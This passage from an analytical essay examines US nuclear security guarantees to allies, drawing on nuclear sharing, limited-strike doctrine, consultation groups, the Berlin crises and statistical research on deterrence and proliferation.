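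Control was looser in practice. In late 1960, Congressman Chet Holifield and other members of a committee on atomic energy visited an airfield in Germany where nuclear-armed aircraft could take off within 15 minutes. A single American officer, often a young man on his first posting, guarded two aircraft at a time. If someone tried to take off without permission, the officer was supposed to report it on a telephone that the host country's personnel controlled. In Britain, a congressman found that British officers held both the American and the British keys for launching Thor missiles. Allies that could get at the weapons had less reason to worry about a hesitant president, but their access also alarmed Washington.

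Sorg's *Understanding Foreign Deployed Nuclear Weapons* asks why the United States kept nuclear weapons abroad after long-range missiles and submarines had made them less useful militarily. Sorg's data on the host countries and the weapons in each largely fitted the aims of reassuring allies that might otherwise have acted independently and projecting American power. The data did not fit the explanations based on extended deterrence. James Schlesinger had similarly said that the size and make-up of American forces in general owed more to the need to reassure protected states than to American requirements alone.

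Sorg and Julian Wucherpfennig then looked at whether people in host countries felt reassured, using existing survey data and an experiment in Germany and the Czech Republic. American deployments, nuclear and conventional, made people see less need for defence, but did not necessarily make them feel better protected. The weapons may still reassure governments, which see more of the planning than voters do. Sorg's data on where the weapons went are evidence about American motives, but cannot show whether the weapons deterred the Soviet Union. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser have studied deterrence by comparing treaties and deployments with the record of attacks.

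Nuclear sharing may spread eastwards. Kochis describes 2026 reports of talks about wider nuclear sharing with Poland, which is buying 32 F-35s, and about Lithuania hosting allied aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs. Lithuania's defence minister said that his country was not considering peacetime deployments, but that in a crisis it should use whatever the American or French arsenals could offer.

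### Smaller nuclear responses

A president might order a small nuclear strike even if he would refuse to order an all-out one. Flexible response, which NATO adopted in 1967, relied on this idea. The allies would first try to stop an attack with conventional forces. If they were losing, they could deliberately escalate to limited nuclear strikes, with general nuclear war as the last resort. Later in the Cold War, the United States added options for limited strikes with its long-range nuclear forces and improved its shorter-range forces.

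Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, revived the idea in a May 2026 speech at the National War College, printed as *The Logic of America’s Defense Strategy*. He said that the United States had to defend important but "not existential" interests against nuclear powers that might care more about the outcome, while keeping the costs and risks in proportion to what Americans had at stake. He proposed to do this mainly through denial, which meant stopping an enemy from seizing and holding an ally's key territory. The enemy would then have to either accept failure or take the risk of escalation itself.

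Colby applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons on 5 August, at the US Strategic Command's Deterrence Symposium in Omaha. He said a review of American nuclear forces was looking for "rationally employable, limited options". Using large strategic weapons, he explained, could cause a catastrophe out of all proportion to the dispute, or, more plausibly, political leaders would refuse to use them (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). De Gaulle had said much the same to Kennedy, but Colby was giving it as a reason to change American plans.

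Supporters of smaller nuclear weapons worry that if an enemy used one, the president would have to choose between doing nothing and responding with overwhelming force. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said that a wider range of launchers would make an adversary less willing to consider using nuclear weapons in a regional war. The United States already has some smaller weapons, including a lower-yield warhead for submarine missiles, and the Navy plans to add a nuclear cruise missile by 2032. Colby and Correll both said that declared policy would not change, but neither made clear whether the United States might use any new weapons first.

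In the threshold model from the previous section, an adversary with 1 to gain and 19 to lose should hold back if the probability of retaliation is above 5 per cent. If it would lose only 4 from a limited strike, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, so retaliation has to be four times as likely to deter it. The risk of a wider war lowers the threshold. If a limited strike has a one-in-five chance of leading to the full loss of 19, the adversary's expected loss is 7 and the threshold is 12.5 per cent. But the president also has to consider that risk before ordering the strike.

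Allies also have to consider where the limited strikes would land. De Gaulle feared a nuclear war confined to Europe, and an American ally near China could now fear one confined to its own region. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that the focus on regional weapons suggested the United States would not, for now, try to stay ahead of Russia and China at the same time in its ability to limit the damage they could do to it (*Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026). If so, American cities would stay exposed after a limited strike, and the United States would have to hope that the enemy also kept its response small.

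There is little evidence yet that any of this has changed what adversaries or allies believe. Colby said the Pentagon would not publish the review, so allied governments will have to learn its contents in private.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling proposed a way to threaten nuclear war without claiming that anyone would deliberately start one. The guarantor can take a step, such as sending troops into a disputed area, after which a clash or a mistake might lead to a war neither side chose. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". It is easier to believe that a president would run this risk than decide to start a nuclear war.

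How much risk a guarantor should accept depends on what the ally is worth to it. Suppose the guarantor counts nuclear war as a loss of 100 and losing the ally as a loss of 10. It should not accept certain war to keep the ally, but it could accept up to a 10 per cent risk of war. An adversary with 1 to gain and 19 to lose should give up once the risk passes 5 per cent, so the guarantor can outlast it. If the guarantor counts losing the ally as a loss of only 2, it should stop at 2 per cent, and the adversary can outlast it. Deliberately risking war therefore helps most where the guarantor already cares a great deal about the ally. It does not help much with Colby's problem of an opponent that cares more.

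The nuclear-armed aircraft that Holifield saw in Germany did leave something to chance, though hardly by design. The report shocked Kennedy, and in 1962 he ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American officials also took steps to reduce the risk of soldiers being killed, which could have led to escalation. They evidently thought the danger was real, which supports Schelling's view that such risks can influence governments. But they also reduced the risk when they could, and an adversary that expects this has less reason to fear escalation.

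### Consultation without control

A protected state that cannot decide when the guarantor uses nuclear weapons can still learn about the plans and try to influence them. The United States first offered its European allies a more ambitious arrangement, the Multilateral Force, which the Kennedy administration promoted from 1963. It was to be a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries on each ship. The allies would have shared ownership and costs, but the United States would have kept a veto over firing. France opposed the plan, Britain was unenthusiastic, and the Soviet Union objected to giving West Germany any share in nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing for it in December 1964.

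Two years later, NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers discuss nuclear forces, plans and the circumstances in which the alliance might use nuclear weapons. Every member except France now takes part. Governments without nuclear weapons can question American plans and help write the guidelines, but they cannot order a strike or veto one by the United States. The United States has promised since 1962 to consult them before using nuclear weapons, but only if time and circumstances permit.

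South Korea obtained a similar but narrower arrangement in 2023, after President Yoon Suk Yeol suggested that his country might have to build its own nuclear weapons. In the Washington Declaration that April, the United States and South Korea agreed to set up a Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG), which first met in July.

The sequence fits an argument in *Promises under Pressure* (Blankenship 2018). Blankenship writes that reassurance is puzzling because it weakens the guarantor's threat to abandon an ally that does too little for its own defence. He argues that guarantors offer it anyway to keep allies from looking for alternatives, and that the allies best able to leave receive the most. His case studies from the 1960s and 1970s show that the United States used reassurance partly to discourage allies from seeking nuclear weapons. An ally that hints at building a bomb may therefore be bargaining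 for a better guarantee.

The NCG gives South Korea information, joint exercises and a role in planning. American and South Korean officials held the group's first simulation, a two-day table-top exercise, in Washington in September 2024, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Joint Statement on the U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Simulation* (2024). The group also works on how South Korea's conventional forces would support American nuclear missions, and at its sixth meeting, in Seoul on 11 June 2026, the two sides signed rules for protecting shared information, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US reaffirm goal of NK denuclearization*. VOA's *미한 핵협의그룹, 북한 비핵화 목표 재확인*, a Korean-language report on the same meeting, adds that they reviewed procedures for consulting each other in a nuclear crisis. There are still no nuclear weapons on South Korean soil, and South Korea doesn't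 get a vote on whether the United States uses American ones.

The group has outlasted the presidents who created it. It did not meet for most of 2025, but that December it held its first meeting of Trump's second term, where the United States repeated its commitment to defend South Korea with all its capabilities, including nuclear ones. The joint statement did not mention North Korea. According to *Seúl y Washington reincorporan la desnuclearización norcoreana a un informe nuclear clave* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the omission led to speculation that the two governments were trying not to spoil a possible meeting between Trump and Kim Jong Un. The June 2026 statement again named North Korea's denuclearisation as a shared goal. So the group can keep working while the guarantor's diplomacy affects what it says publicly about the threat.

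On 4 December 2026, South Korea's defence ministry announced that the seventh meeting would be held in Washington the following Monday and Tuesday. The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on NK nuclear deterrence* (2026) reported that the meeting would again discuss how to strengthen the alliance's nuclear deterrence. Kim met Xi Jinping in Beijing that week, and their summit statement did not mention North Korea's nuclear weapons.

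## Have nuclear guarantees prevented attacks?

No state has invaded a European member of NATO, Japan or South Korea since the United States promised to defend it. The guarantees may be the reason, but nobody invaded Sweden, Switzerland or Austria during the Cold War either, and they had no guarantee. A government that considered an attack and decided against it seldom explains why, and its officials may not remember or report their reasons accurately. Arms Control Wonk (2013) complained that people usually prove deterrence "by absence", claiming success whenever the state they threatened does nothing.

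Comparing protected with unprotected states is an imperfect test of nuclear guarantees, because guarantors choose whom to protect. If they choose countries in danger, adversaries may attack those countries fairly often even though the guarantee helps, and the comparison will understate its value. If they avoid countries that might drag them into a war, the comparison will overstate it. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, but has never invaded a NATO member. But NATO had said in 1995 that it would consider whether applicants had settled their territorial disputes, so some of the countries most likely to be invaded were also the hardest to admit.

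### Threats made during a crisis

Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work*, studied 54 cases of immediate deterrence from 1900 to 1980, in which one state threatened another and a third state, the defender, threatened to fight to protect the target. In their statistical analysis, defenders succeeded more often when they had close economic and political ties to the protected state and when the local military balance favoured them. Nuclear weapons, the overall strategic balance, the defender's firmness in earlier crises and formal alliances made no systematic difference to success. When deterrence failed, however, defenders were more willing to go to war for a formal ally.

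Paul Huth revised the collection to 58 cases for *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988). Defenders did better if they could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory, which supports Reiter and Poast's preference for larger forces over tripwires. They also did better if they matched the other side's moves, without giving way or refusing all compromise. Deterrence was more likely to fail if the defender had backed down or been intransigent in the past. This differs from the 1984 result on firmness and shows how much such findings depend on how researchers measure past behaviour.

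Huth and Russett counted 34 successes for deterrence in the 58 cases, or 59 per cent. In *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990) they reported that the 1988 model classified 84 per cent of the outcomes correctly, 25 percentage points more than if it had predicted success every time. Huth had fitted the model to those same cases, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) objected that many of these cases were not attempts to deter an attack. They argued that a government may move troops or make threats without meaning to attack, so researchers need other evidence of its intentions. They reviewed most of the collection and accepted only ten cases, of which at most two were successes. The only success they considered robust was in 1964, when the United States kept Turkey from invading Cyprus by threatening to suspend economic aid.

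The two sides disagreed, for example, about Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946. Lebow and Stein found no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning to invade. Huth and Russett replied that British intelligence had reported Soviet troop movements consistent with a possible attack, and that researchers should judge a threat by what the threatening state does. They added that many crises have no documents showing intentions, and that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for reading the documents that do exist. Scholars also disagreed about the Berlin blockade of 1948. Alexander George and Richard Smoke had scored it as a failure of American deterrence because the Soviet Union imposed the blockade, while Huth and Russett counted it as a success because they were asking whether the Soviet Union would use military force.

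Threats are still hard to count. Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024, but the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) judged most of them to be frightening talk or gestures, with no change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. A success rate that included all 135 would therefore mean very little. The paper did find evidence of serious preparation at least once, in September and October 2022, when Russian commanders seemed to be setting the stage for using nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian advances.

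### Why a firm promise can seem to fail

In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, the political scientist James Fearon (2002) argued that even perfect records would not settle the dispute. He pointed out that a crisis begins only after general deterrence has failed, and that states decide whether to start one partly by asking how likely the defender is to fight. If nobody expects the defender to fight, even a state with little at stake may make a threat to see what it can get. But only a state that badly wants its prize will start a crisis when everybody expects the defender to fight, and a further warning is unlikely to stop it. A firm guarantee can therefore prevent many crises and still have a poor success rate in the ones that occur.

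Invented numbers can illustrate this in the threshold model. Suppose 100 adversaries would each lose 19 if the guarantor retaliated, and their gains from a successful attack range from 0.1 to 10 in equal steps. Each adversary starts a crisis if an attack seems worthwhile, and the guarantor then issues a warning that makes retaliation seem more likely.

| | Weak guarantee | Firm guarantee |
|---|---|---|
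| Expected chance of retaliation before the crisis | 2% | 20% |
| Adversaries that start a crisis | 97 | 53 |
| Expected chance of retaliation after the warning | 20% | 25% |
| Adversaries that attack | 53 | 37 |
| Share of crises in which the adversary backs down | 45% | 30% |

The firm guarantee prevents 16 attacks that the weak one does not, but a researcher who studied only the crises would conclude that the firm one worked less well.

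Fearon illustrated the argument with two German decisions. In the Venezuelan debt dispute of 1903, Germany had not expected the United States to resist. When Theodore Roosevelt concentrated warships in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it was doubtful that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor thought there was about an even chance that Russia would fight, but he still supported Austria's demands on Serbia. After Russia mobilised, German leaders believed that it would fight, but they did not back down.

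Fearon's argument also helps to explain Lebow and Stein's result. They kept the cases in which both sides' threats were most believable, where he would expect deterrence to fail most often. His argument doesn't prove that Huth and Russett coded the other cases correctly. Fearon also thought both pairs paid too little attention to bargaining. A warning may limit the adversary to a small concession when it would otherwise have got a large one, and neither "success" nor "failure" describes that result well. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* partly addresses this problem by counting compromise as a separate outcome in a new collection of cases from 1895 to 1985.

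Older research reviewed by Huth and Russett fits Fearon's distinction. Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss found that small states allied with a major power received fewer threats than other small states, and that the threats they did receive led to war less often. Jacek Kugler found that nuclear powers got their way in only about half of the crises he studied, even when the other side had no nuclear weapons. Huth and Russett thought problems with case selection and measurement made this work inconclusive.

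Results on nuclear weapons also change with the statistical method. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, used the same basic reasoning as Huth and Russett, but in their model each side has to guess what the other wants. They found that nuclear weapons and alliances did influence both the attacker's and the defender's decisions. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that some researchers have found that nuclear weapons have no effect on crises, while others have found limited or substantial effects. It argues that these findings differ partly because there are different kinds of nuclear crises, so the answer depends on which ones a researcher includes.

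### Treaties compared with bombs on allied soil

A study of general deterrence has to include years without attacks. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) asked whether a nuclear power can deter attacks on its allies by announcing a commitment or has to station nuclear weapons on their soil. They identified all 23 publicly known foreign deployments between 1945 and 2000 and compared the host countries' risk of attack with that of other states.

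Hosting nuclear weapons had no measurable effect on a state's risk of being attacked. *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, the researchers' summary of their work, calls the difference between hosts and other states "statistically negligible". Having an ally with nuclear weapons reduced the risk by far more than an ordinary alliance did. In the terms of the previous section, the researchers found evidence that tying one's hands with a public treaty deters attacks, but no evidence that also sinking costs in a deployment deters them further.

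This is the best statistical evidence that nuclear guarantees prevent attacks, though it has weaknesses. States with nuclear weapons usually have strong conventional forces too, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Nuclear states also choose their allies. If a government signs treaties only with countries it would have defended anyway, its interest in those countries may be what deters attacks, and the treaty may only make that interest public.

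The comparison could have hidden a real protective effect of deployments if the United States had sent bombs to the allies in most danger. Sorg's data make this less likely, since they suggest that the United States chose hosts mainly to reassure allies and project power. However, most hosts already had an American guarantee. If adversaries expected the United States to fight for these countries anyway, the bombs could add little protection. The finding is therefore weak evidence of what a deployment would do for a country whose guarantee its enemies doubt.

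### Does a bigger arsenal protect allies better?

Some American strategists argue that a president who could destroy much of an enemy's nuclear force would be readier to defend an ally. Suh, in *Nuclear balance and extended deterrence*, tested this idea on the alliances led by the two superpowers during the Cold War. Suh found no evidence that allies were targeted in militarised disputes less often when their guarantor had a larger nuclear advantage over the other superpower. This result held across several statistical models and many ways of measuring the nuclear balance.

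That result is consistent with the threshold model, in which extra weapons add no deterrence once an adversary thinks the risk of retaliation is too high. It could also mean that the disputes were too minor for anyone to consider nuclear war. And with only two superpowers to study, it is hard to separate the effects of the nuclear balance from those of everything else that changed during the Cold War.

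American planners are reconsidering the size of their arsenal because they may have to deter Russia and China at the same time. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) finds serious flaws in both the logic and the evidence for superiority. It argues that nuclear crises are too personal, uncertain and dependent on context for the number of weapons to predict their outcome. *More Is Not Better* (Albessard, 2026) warns that an American build-up would carry risks for extended deterrence.

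How the United States planned to use its nuclear weapons may matter more than how many it had. In September 2026, Brookings' *Nuclear credibility in theory and in practice* examined whether some American nuclear strategies coincided with fewer nuclear crises than others. This comparison has the same problem as comparing protected and unprotected states. A government that expects trouble may adopt a tougher strategy, so tough strategies could coincide with many crises without causing them.

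### How often do allies keep their word?

According to the older of the two estimates that Narang cites, states failed their allies about three-quarters of the time. That estimate was based on counting an ally as unreliable if it stayed out of a war. In 2000 the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and her colleagues instead read the treaties to see what each ally had promised and whether the war triggered that promise. They found that states had honoured about 75 per cent of their commitments from 1816 to 1944.

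In a 2018 paper, Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 and found that states had honoured about 50 per cent of the commitments that wars triggered, a much lower rate than Leeds's. The rate was 66 per cent before 1945 and only 22 per cent afterwards, so most of the difference from Leeds's figure comes from the later wars. Leeds's count and theirs both include promises of neutrality and non-aggression. For defence pacts alone, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found a rate of 41 per cent.

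Adversaries mostly test the unreliable alliances, so the figures of 22 and 41 per cent do not measure the chance that an ally of the United States would receive help. Suppose states would honour 800 alliances 90 per cent of the time and another 200 alliances 30 per cent of the time, for an average of 78 per cent. If adversaries test 1 per cent of the reliable alliances and 20 per cent of the unreliable ones, 48 wars will follow, and the allies will help in about 19 of them, or 40 per cent.

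This may partly explain the low rate after 1945. NATO and the American alliances in Asia faced no full-scale invasion in those years, so they added few cases of a guarantor keeping or breaking its promise. But adversaries' choice of targets does not excuse every failure. In September 2022 Azerbaijan attacked positions inside Armenia, a member of Russia's post-Soviet alliance, and killed about 200 Armenian soldiers. Armenia asked the alliance for military help, but the alliance sent a fact-finding mission instead. Russia was fighting in Ukraine and had its own reasons to stay on good terms with Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan had probably taken both into account when it attacked.

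### Berlin, 1958–1961

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to withdraw their troops from West Berlin and let it become a demilitarised "free city". Otherwise, he would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany and hand it control of the routes to the city. If the Western powers then tried to force their way through, he warned, the Soviet Union would fight on East Germany's side. West Berlin was neither a state nor a member of NATO, but the North Atlantic Treaty covered its members' occupation forces in Europe, so an attack on the garrisons would have fallen under Article 5.

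President Eisenhower refused to withdraw from West Berlin. He told reporters in March 1959 that the United States would not fight a ground war in Europe, which seemed to leave nuclear war as the only military option. At the same press conference, he said he did not know how anyone could free anything with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev's deadline passed in May while foreign ministers were negotiating in Geneva, where the Western powers offered to limit the size of their garrisons in the city.

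Khrushchev renewed the demand when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, and set a deadline of the end of the year. On 25 July Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for defence, announced a call-up of reserves, and said that the United States would regard an attack on West Berlin as an attack on all the allies. He promised to defend the Western garrisons, their access to the city and the freedom of West Berlin's people, but he did not promise to keep the border between East and West Berlin open.

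East Germany closed that border on 13 August. More than two and a half million people had left the country since 1949, many of them through Berlin. The Western governments protested but did not try to reopen the crossings. Kennedy sent about 1,500 soldiers along the motorway through East Germany to reinforce the garrison, and they arrived unhindered. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October. Ten days later, Soviet and American tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie in a dispute over American officials' right to enter East Berlin. Both sides withdrew their tanks after private contacts between the two leaders.

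Khrushchev did not believe that the Western powers would go to war over his demand. According to the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, he told the Soviet leadership in May 1961 that he put the chance of avoiding war above 95 per cent. He therefore accepted a risk of just under 5 per cent, Healey's figure for what it took to deter the Soviet Union. But he accepted that risk to make a demand, and he never took the step he had threatened. Kennedy feared that Khrushchev doubted American resolve and would go too far. He wanted more conventional forces partly because he thought Khrushchev would not believe a threat to go straight to nuclear war.

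The outcome supports a limited claim for deterrence. Khrushchev twice set a deadline and let it pass, and Western troops stayed in West Berlin. A separate treaty with East Germany would have let its guards stop a Western convoy and start a clash that might have drawn in the Soviet Union, so the expectation of Western resistance gave him a good reason not to sign. The crisis is not evidence that the guarantee prevented an invasion, because Khrushchev did not intend one. He also needed the treaty less once the wall had stopped East Germany's loss of population.

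Berlin also gives little support to the case for nuclear superiority. Khrushchev made the demand twice, even though the United States was far ahead in weapons that could reach the other side's homeland and he knew how few long-range missiles he had. He dropped the deadline on 17 October 1961, four days before Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, described the American advantage in a public speech. Some accounts nevertheless credit that speech with ending the crisis. Khrushchev's private knowledge of Soviet weakness may still have made him more cautious.

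Berlin would count as a success under Huth and Russett's test, because the Soviet Union did not use force on any scale. It might not count at all under Lebow and Stein's, because Khrushchev was not planning to attack. Fearon would ask what the Western powers would have given up if they had not threatened to resist. Their offer on the garrisons suggests they might have conceded more.

### No nuclear weapon used for an ally

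No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, before any of these guarantees existed, so no guarantor has ever used one to defend an ally. This does not prove that the American promise is a bluff, because guarantors have hardly had an occasion to do so. Azerbaijan's attack on Armenia was far too small to make a nuclear response plausible, and no adversary has mounted a full-scale invasion of NATO, Japan or South Korea while an American guarantee was in force.

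Even several real tests would leave much uncertainty. Suppose that adversaries had invaded ten protected states and that the guarantor had a 26 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each time. There would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that it never used them in the ten wars. Ten wars without nuclear use therefore could not rule out a probability five times Healey's 5 per cent.

The closest evidence comes from Korea and Vietnam, where the United States fought to defend weaker states and lost about 36,000 and 58,000 soldiers without using nuclear weapons. South Korea had no defence treaty when the North invaded in 1950, and South Vietnam was covered only by a protocol to a regional pact, so neither war tested a guarantee like NATO's. Neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had nuclear weapons, although both had Soviet support. American presidents accepted heavy losses, and in Vietnam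 defeat, rather than use nuclear weapons. That should lower an ally's estimate of how readily a president would use them against a country that could strike back at American cities. Both wars also show that the United States may send large armies to defend a country even when it will not use nuclear weapons, and an adversary planning an invasion has to allow for that.

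## Do protected states seek nuclear weapons less often?

Norwegian People's Aid counts 33 umbrella states, which by definition have no nuclear weapons of their own, so their lack of weapons isn't evidence that guarantees work. Britain and France belong to NATO, like most of the 33, but are not on the list because they built the bomb. By the same count, about 150 other countries have neither a nuclear guarantee nor nuclear weapons, and most of them never tried to get the weapons. To learn whether guarantees make a difference, researchers have to compare how often protected and unprotected states started seeking nuclear weapons, and account for other differences between them.

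### Counting attempts to build a bomb

Few states have built a nuclear weapon, so statistical studies also count the steps towards one. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path into three stages. A state explores nuclear weapons when its government authorises study of the option or links nuclear research to its defence agencies. It pursues them when it goes further, for example with a cabinet-level decision to build one or with equipment that has no civilian use, and acquires them when it has a working weapon. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, used two stages, having a weapons programme and possessing weapons, and treated the first as a practical precondition for the second. According to Gartzke and Kroenig's introduction to a 2014 collection of such studies, most of its contributors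 used or refined these measures.

Whether guarantees appear to work can depend on which stage of a nuclear program a researcher counts. Suppose that ten out of 50 protected states and ten out of 50 unprotected ones explore nuclear weapons, but only two of the protected states and six of the unprotected ones go on to pursue them. A researcher who counts exploration will conclude that guarantees make no difference, while one who counts pursuit will conclude that they cut the risk by two thirds. Guarantees probably have the least effect on exploration, since an ally may explore openly to bargain for better protection.

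Singh and Way used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state takes a step towards nuclear weapons in a given year if it has not already done so. Small differences in yearly risk add up over time. If a guarantee halves a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance that a state takes that step within 30 years falls from 26 to 14 per cent.

But states have begun so few nuclear weapons programmes that reclassifying a handful of them can remove a difference of this size. Suppose protected states began 5 programmes in a combined 1,000 years, and unprotected states began 40 in a combined 4,000 years. The protected rate would be 0.5 per cent a year, half the unprotected rate of 1 per cent. If another researcher decided that three of the 40 programmes began under a guarantee, the rates would become roughly 0.8 and 0.9 per cent.

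### What counts as protection

Researchers disagree about which states count as protected. In 2015, Rapp-Hooper found that no study had yet defined a nuclear umbrella alliance. Most statistical studies have used formal defence pacts with a nuclear power as a substitute. The political scientist Lauren Sukin lists some of the resulting errors in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*. She writes that the usual data on defence pacts leave out the American treaty with South Korea because the Korean War never formally ended. Some proliferation studies also include pacts from 1945 between the United States and Latin American countries that would not have involved any nuclear promise.

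Omitting South Korea's treaty from the data and counting Latin American countries as protected both tend to make guarantees look more effective. Without the treaty, South Korea's 1970s weapons programme counts against unprotected states. Most Latin American countries never showed any interest in a bomb, and counting them as protected gives the guarantee credit for this. Counting Argentina and Brazil as protected has the opposite effect, because their nuclear programmes aroused suspicion in the 1970s and 1980s.

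A pact also counts the same in these data whether or not anyone believes it. Sukin doubts that the American promise carries equal weight in Estonia and Britain, although both rely on the same treaty. Narang tried to capture such differences by measuring how precise and institutionalised each pact was. In the appendix to *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) instead used each case's history to judge which side a nuclear power would probably have taken in a war, and recorded whether the alliance was formal or informal. Their method can identify a commitment that no treaty contains, but a researcher who already knows that a state sought nuclear weapons may be readier to judge that its protection was weak.

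### What the comparisons found

Singh and Way found that proliferation was strongly associated with the lack of a great-power guarantee. It was also associated with economic development, external threats and weak integration in the world economy. Other scholars later questioned whether guarantees reduced proliferation. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, responded with a statistical analysis of many countries and a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce states' inclination to seek nuclear weapons, as American policymakers had long assumed.

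Dan Reiter argued in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* that different kinds of security commitment can have different effects. An outside promise can reduce a threatened state's fear of abandonment, and so its motive for building a bomb. But foreign nuclear weapons on its soil may increase its fear of entrapment, so it may refuse them. Reiter therefore examined alliances and foreign-deployed weapons separately. Combining them into one measure of "commitment" could hide a benefit of one and a drawback of the other.

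Monteiro and Debs think the effect of a guarantee depends on which state receives it. In their account, only very powerful states and weak states without an "ironclad" guarantee have decided that the bomb was essential to their security. If that is right, an average over all states understates a guarantee's effect on weak states, because it includes powerful states that no promise would have swayed.

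Most of this evidence favours guarantees, but the United States did not assign them at random. Many of its allies also traded heavily with the rest of the world, and Singh and Way found that such countries were less likely to proliferate regardless of guarantees. Domestic politics may matter too. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) accepted earlier research that identified great-power alliances as a factor, but argued that it had wrongly dismissed regime type because it had not separated dictatorships dominated by a single leader from other regimes. If guarantors rarely protect such dictatorships, a comparison that ignores regime type will attribute some of its effect to the guarantee.

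Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that proliferation also leads great powers to tighten their commitments. On this account, they threaten sanctions to stop a nuclear programme where they can impose them, and offer stronger guarantees where they cannot. Guarantees would then go disproportionately to states that already wanted a bomb, which would make them look less effective than they are. Some known biases therefore overstate the effect of guarantees and others understate it, so simply lowering the published estimates would not correct them.

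Even a correct estimate of how much protection reduces proliferation may not explain why it does. A protected state may do without a bomb because the guarantee makes it feel safe, or because its guarantor threatens to leave if it builds one. Both produce the same low rate of proliferation. The difference matters to a guarantor that plans to loosen its commitment, since it would lose its leverage as well as the ally's trust.

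### Can the models predict anything?

Statistical models of rare events can fit past cases closely and still fail to predict new ones, so researchers usually check a model by fitting it to part of the data and seeing how well it predicts the rest. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) tested the literature's main variables this way. Only a minority strongly explained the existing pattern, and even fewer improved predictions. Bell concluded that the findings were more tentative than scholars typically understood. Solingen agreed in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*. She was not a neutral judge, because she had long argued that the political strategies of domestic elites explain nuclear choices better than alliances do.

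Guarantees could have an effect even if they do little to improve predictions. If protection halves a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the best forecast for any country in any year is still that it will not start a programme, with or without a guarantee. Bell's results are a reason to distrust precise estimates and to suspect that some statistically significant findings arose by chance in a small dataset.

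Other researchers have built models for forecasting from the start. *Predicting Proliferation* (Kaplow and Gartzke 2016) used statistical learning to find out which theories accurately predict cases that were not used to develop them. Researchers at PNNL, an American government laboratory, tested their model by "back-casting", which meant entering the data for a past year and comparing the forecast with Singh and Way's classification of each country. They used past years because too few countries are seeking weapons at any one time to provide a test, and they acknowledged that their final models were not perfectly calibrated.

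The causes of proliferation may also have changed over time. Kaplow's *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) notes that most earlier research treated them as constant. He fitted models to successive periods, tested each on other periods, and found that the dynamics had shifted. An average over all the years since 1945 may therefore be a poor guide to the present. It combines years when any country could lawfully build a bomb with years when nearly all protected states had given up that right by joining the NPT. After 1970, the treaty's effect is hard to separate from the guarantee's.

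### Can a promise be too believable?

All these studies assume that an ally will want a bomb less if it trusts its guarantor more. Sukin thinks this leaves out a fear like de Gaulle's, that a guarantor might be too ready to fight a nuclear war on allied soil. The guarantor may escalate to impress its other allies and adversaries. The steps it takes to make its promise credible, such as putting troops in an enemy's path or stationing nuclear weapons abroad, can also make an accident or a misunderstanding more likely.

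An ally that fears such a war may want its own weapons to gain influence. Sukin gives the example of the British debate over the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Lord Salisbury, a senior minister, worried that Britain could not restrain "impatient elements" in Washington without its own bomb.

Her argument requires a small change to the earlier model of the ally's choice, where *a* is the chance of an attack, *q* the chance that the guarantor helps and *L* the ally's loss if it does not. The new terms are *u*, the chance that a fully committed guarantor brings about a nuclear war the ally did not want, and *W*, the ally's loss in that war. If this danger grows in proportion to the guarantor's commitment, the expected loss from relying on it is *a*(1 − *q*)*L* + *quW*. A higher *q* reduces that loss only while *aL* is greater than *uW*. If *L* and *W* are equal, a more credible guarantee leaves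 the ally worse off once it thinks a fully committed guarantor is more likely to bring about an unwanted nuclear war than its enemy is to attack.

Even then, an ally's own bomb is worth having only if it makes the unwanted war less likely or less damaging, and it is not obvious why it would. A small arsenal could not stop an American president from escalating, and the ally can also seek influence through consultations, which cost much less.

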